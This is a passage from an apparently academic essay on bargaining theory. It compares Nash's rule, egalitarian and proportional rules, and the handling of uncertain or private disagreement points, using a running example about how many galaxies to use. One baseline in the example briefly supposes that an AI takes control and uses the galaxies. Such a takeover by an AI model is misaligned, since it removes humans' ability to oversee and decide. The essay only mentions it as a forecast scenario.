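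A bent frontier can make a much larger difference. With the safeguards from section seven, full use of the galaxies is worth 90 to the expansionists and −10 to a party that objects to suffering, so the frontier runs from (0, 0) through (90, −10) to (100, −100). Suppose the baseline is equally likely to be the untouched universe or unrestricted use. If the parties wait to find out which applies, they end up with that baseline, because both baselines are already on the frontier, and their average utilities are 50 and −50. If they agree beforehand, they measure from (50, −50) and put safeguards everywhere, which gives them 90 and −10, or 40 more each than the average from waiting.

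Early agreement doesn't always help both sides. For example, the two baselines could instead be (0, −100) and (0, −4). In the second, others cause a little suffering and the expansionists get nothing. From (0, −100), Nash's rule selects using all 100 galaxies with safeguards, for utilities of 90 and −10. From (0, −4), it selects using only 20 with safeguards, for utilities of 18 and −2. Waiting therefore gives average utilities of 54 and −6. Early agreement applies the rule to the average baseline, (0, −52), and the result is again all 100 galaxies with safeguards. Compared with waiting, the expansionists gain 36 and the other side loses 4.

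Under the egalitarian rule, neither side has a reason to delay. The rule would use 100 safeguarded galaxies starting from the first of these baselines, 4 from the second and 52 from their average. In *Individual disagreement point concavity and the bargaining problem*, Bossert and Peters (2022) characterise Kalai's proportional rules, which include the egalitarian rule, using a weak form of the requirement that nobody should lose by agreeing early. People who want to remove every incentive to stall may therefore have to give up Nash's rule and find a way to compare units.

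### Doing without probabilities

*Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Bossert and Peters, 1999) considers parties who know the two possible baselines but not their probabilities. Each party judges a rule by the smallest gain that party might receive. A rule is efficient in this sense if no other pair of deals, one for each baseline, would raise every party's smallest gain.

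Nash's rule can fail this test. With safeguards available, it gives the expansionists a gain of 45 and the other side a gain of 5 from the baseline (0, −10), and gives each side 40 from (50, −50). The smallest gains are therefore 40 for the expansionists and 5 for the other side. A choice slightly better for the other side in the first case could give gains of 42 and 5.3, and one slightly better for the expansionists in the second could give 41 and 31. Each side's smallest gain would then be larger, at 41 for the expansionists and 5.3 for the other side.

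Bossert and Peters prove that the rules that pass all follow a path. The parties' gains start from the baseline and move along this path until they reach the frontier, and no party's gain falls as another's rises. Equal gains are one such path, but there are countless others, and the theorem doesn't select among them. The parties no longer argue about probabilities, but they have to agree on how much one side should gain for each unit the other gains. They also have to find out eventually which baseline is the true one, which is possible if the uncertainty is about next year's weather but not if it is about whether an untouched universe is a fair starting point.

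### Where the probabilities come from

One objection to averaging is that the probabilities need a justification too. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the untouched universe to the present plan adds eight galaxies to the result. Different probabilities for the three baselines can produce any number from 0 to 80, the same range the parties were already arguing over. The non-use side will want a high probability for (0, 0), and the expansionists will want one for (80, −80). If they bargain over the probabilities, that bargain needs its own disagreement point. If they average over several proposed sets of probabilities, they need weights for the proposals, and those weights need a justification in turn.

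The outcome Nash's rule selects changes continuously with the baseline (section two), so small honest mistakes about the probabilities change it only slightly. This helps little when each side has a reason to distort the probabilities as much as it can.

The parties also can't solve the problem by asking each other about their fallbacks. *Two-person bargaining when the disagreement point is private information* (Van Damme and Lang, 2025) studies parties who both know that failing to agree would be wasteful but don't know each other's fallbacks. If the frontier is straight, as it is for the galaxies, a party's expected payoff can't depend on its fallback under any procedure that always reaches an efficient deal. If a better fallback brought a better deal, a party with a poor fallback would claim to have a better one.

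A defender of averaging can reply that disputes about probabilities are at least partly factual. People can study whether an AI would take control and what it would do with the galaxies, and evidence should bring honest estimates closer together. Averaging the baselines is also the right way to forecast the result of a breakdown, because a breakdown would be a gamble among those futures.

This reply works well for (0, −100), although the size of the −100 also depends on how bad the non-use side thinks an AI's use would be. It works for (80, −80) if the figure is a prediction of what the expansionists would do after failed talks. If the figure instead represents a right to keep what one already has, no observation can make it more or less probable. Likewise, the untouched universe has a factual probability if it is a forecast of extinction without a successor, but not if it expresses the principle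 that nobody should have to accept a loss. Threats are an intermediate case, because whether someone would carry out a threat is a question of fact, but one that the threatener can influence. A point that combines each side's worst utility may have no chance of happening.

For moral theories in one person's mind, hardly any factual question remains, since Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. A person could still have a degree of confidence that a certain baseline is the right one, but this confidence isn't the probability of an event. It is unclear why someone unsure which baseline is fair should measure gains from an average of the candidates.

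The running example shows roughly how much of the disagreement evidence could settle. Suppose the AI future and the plan to use 80 galaxies are forecasts, while the untouched universe is a moral claim with a weight of one third. If the forecasts are equally likely, they average 65 galaxies, and including the moral claim lowers the result to 43. New evidence could at most make one forecast certain, which would move the result to 33 or 53. If the forecasts stay equally likely, changing the moral claim's weight from one to zero moves the result from 0 to 65. Even perfect knowledge of what would happen without an agreement would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place.
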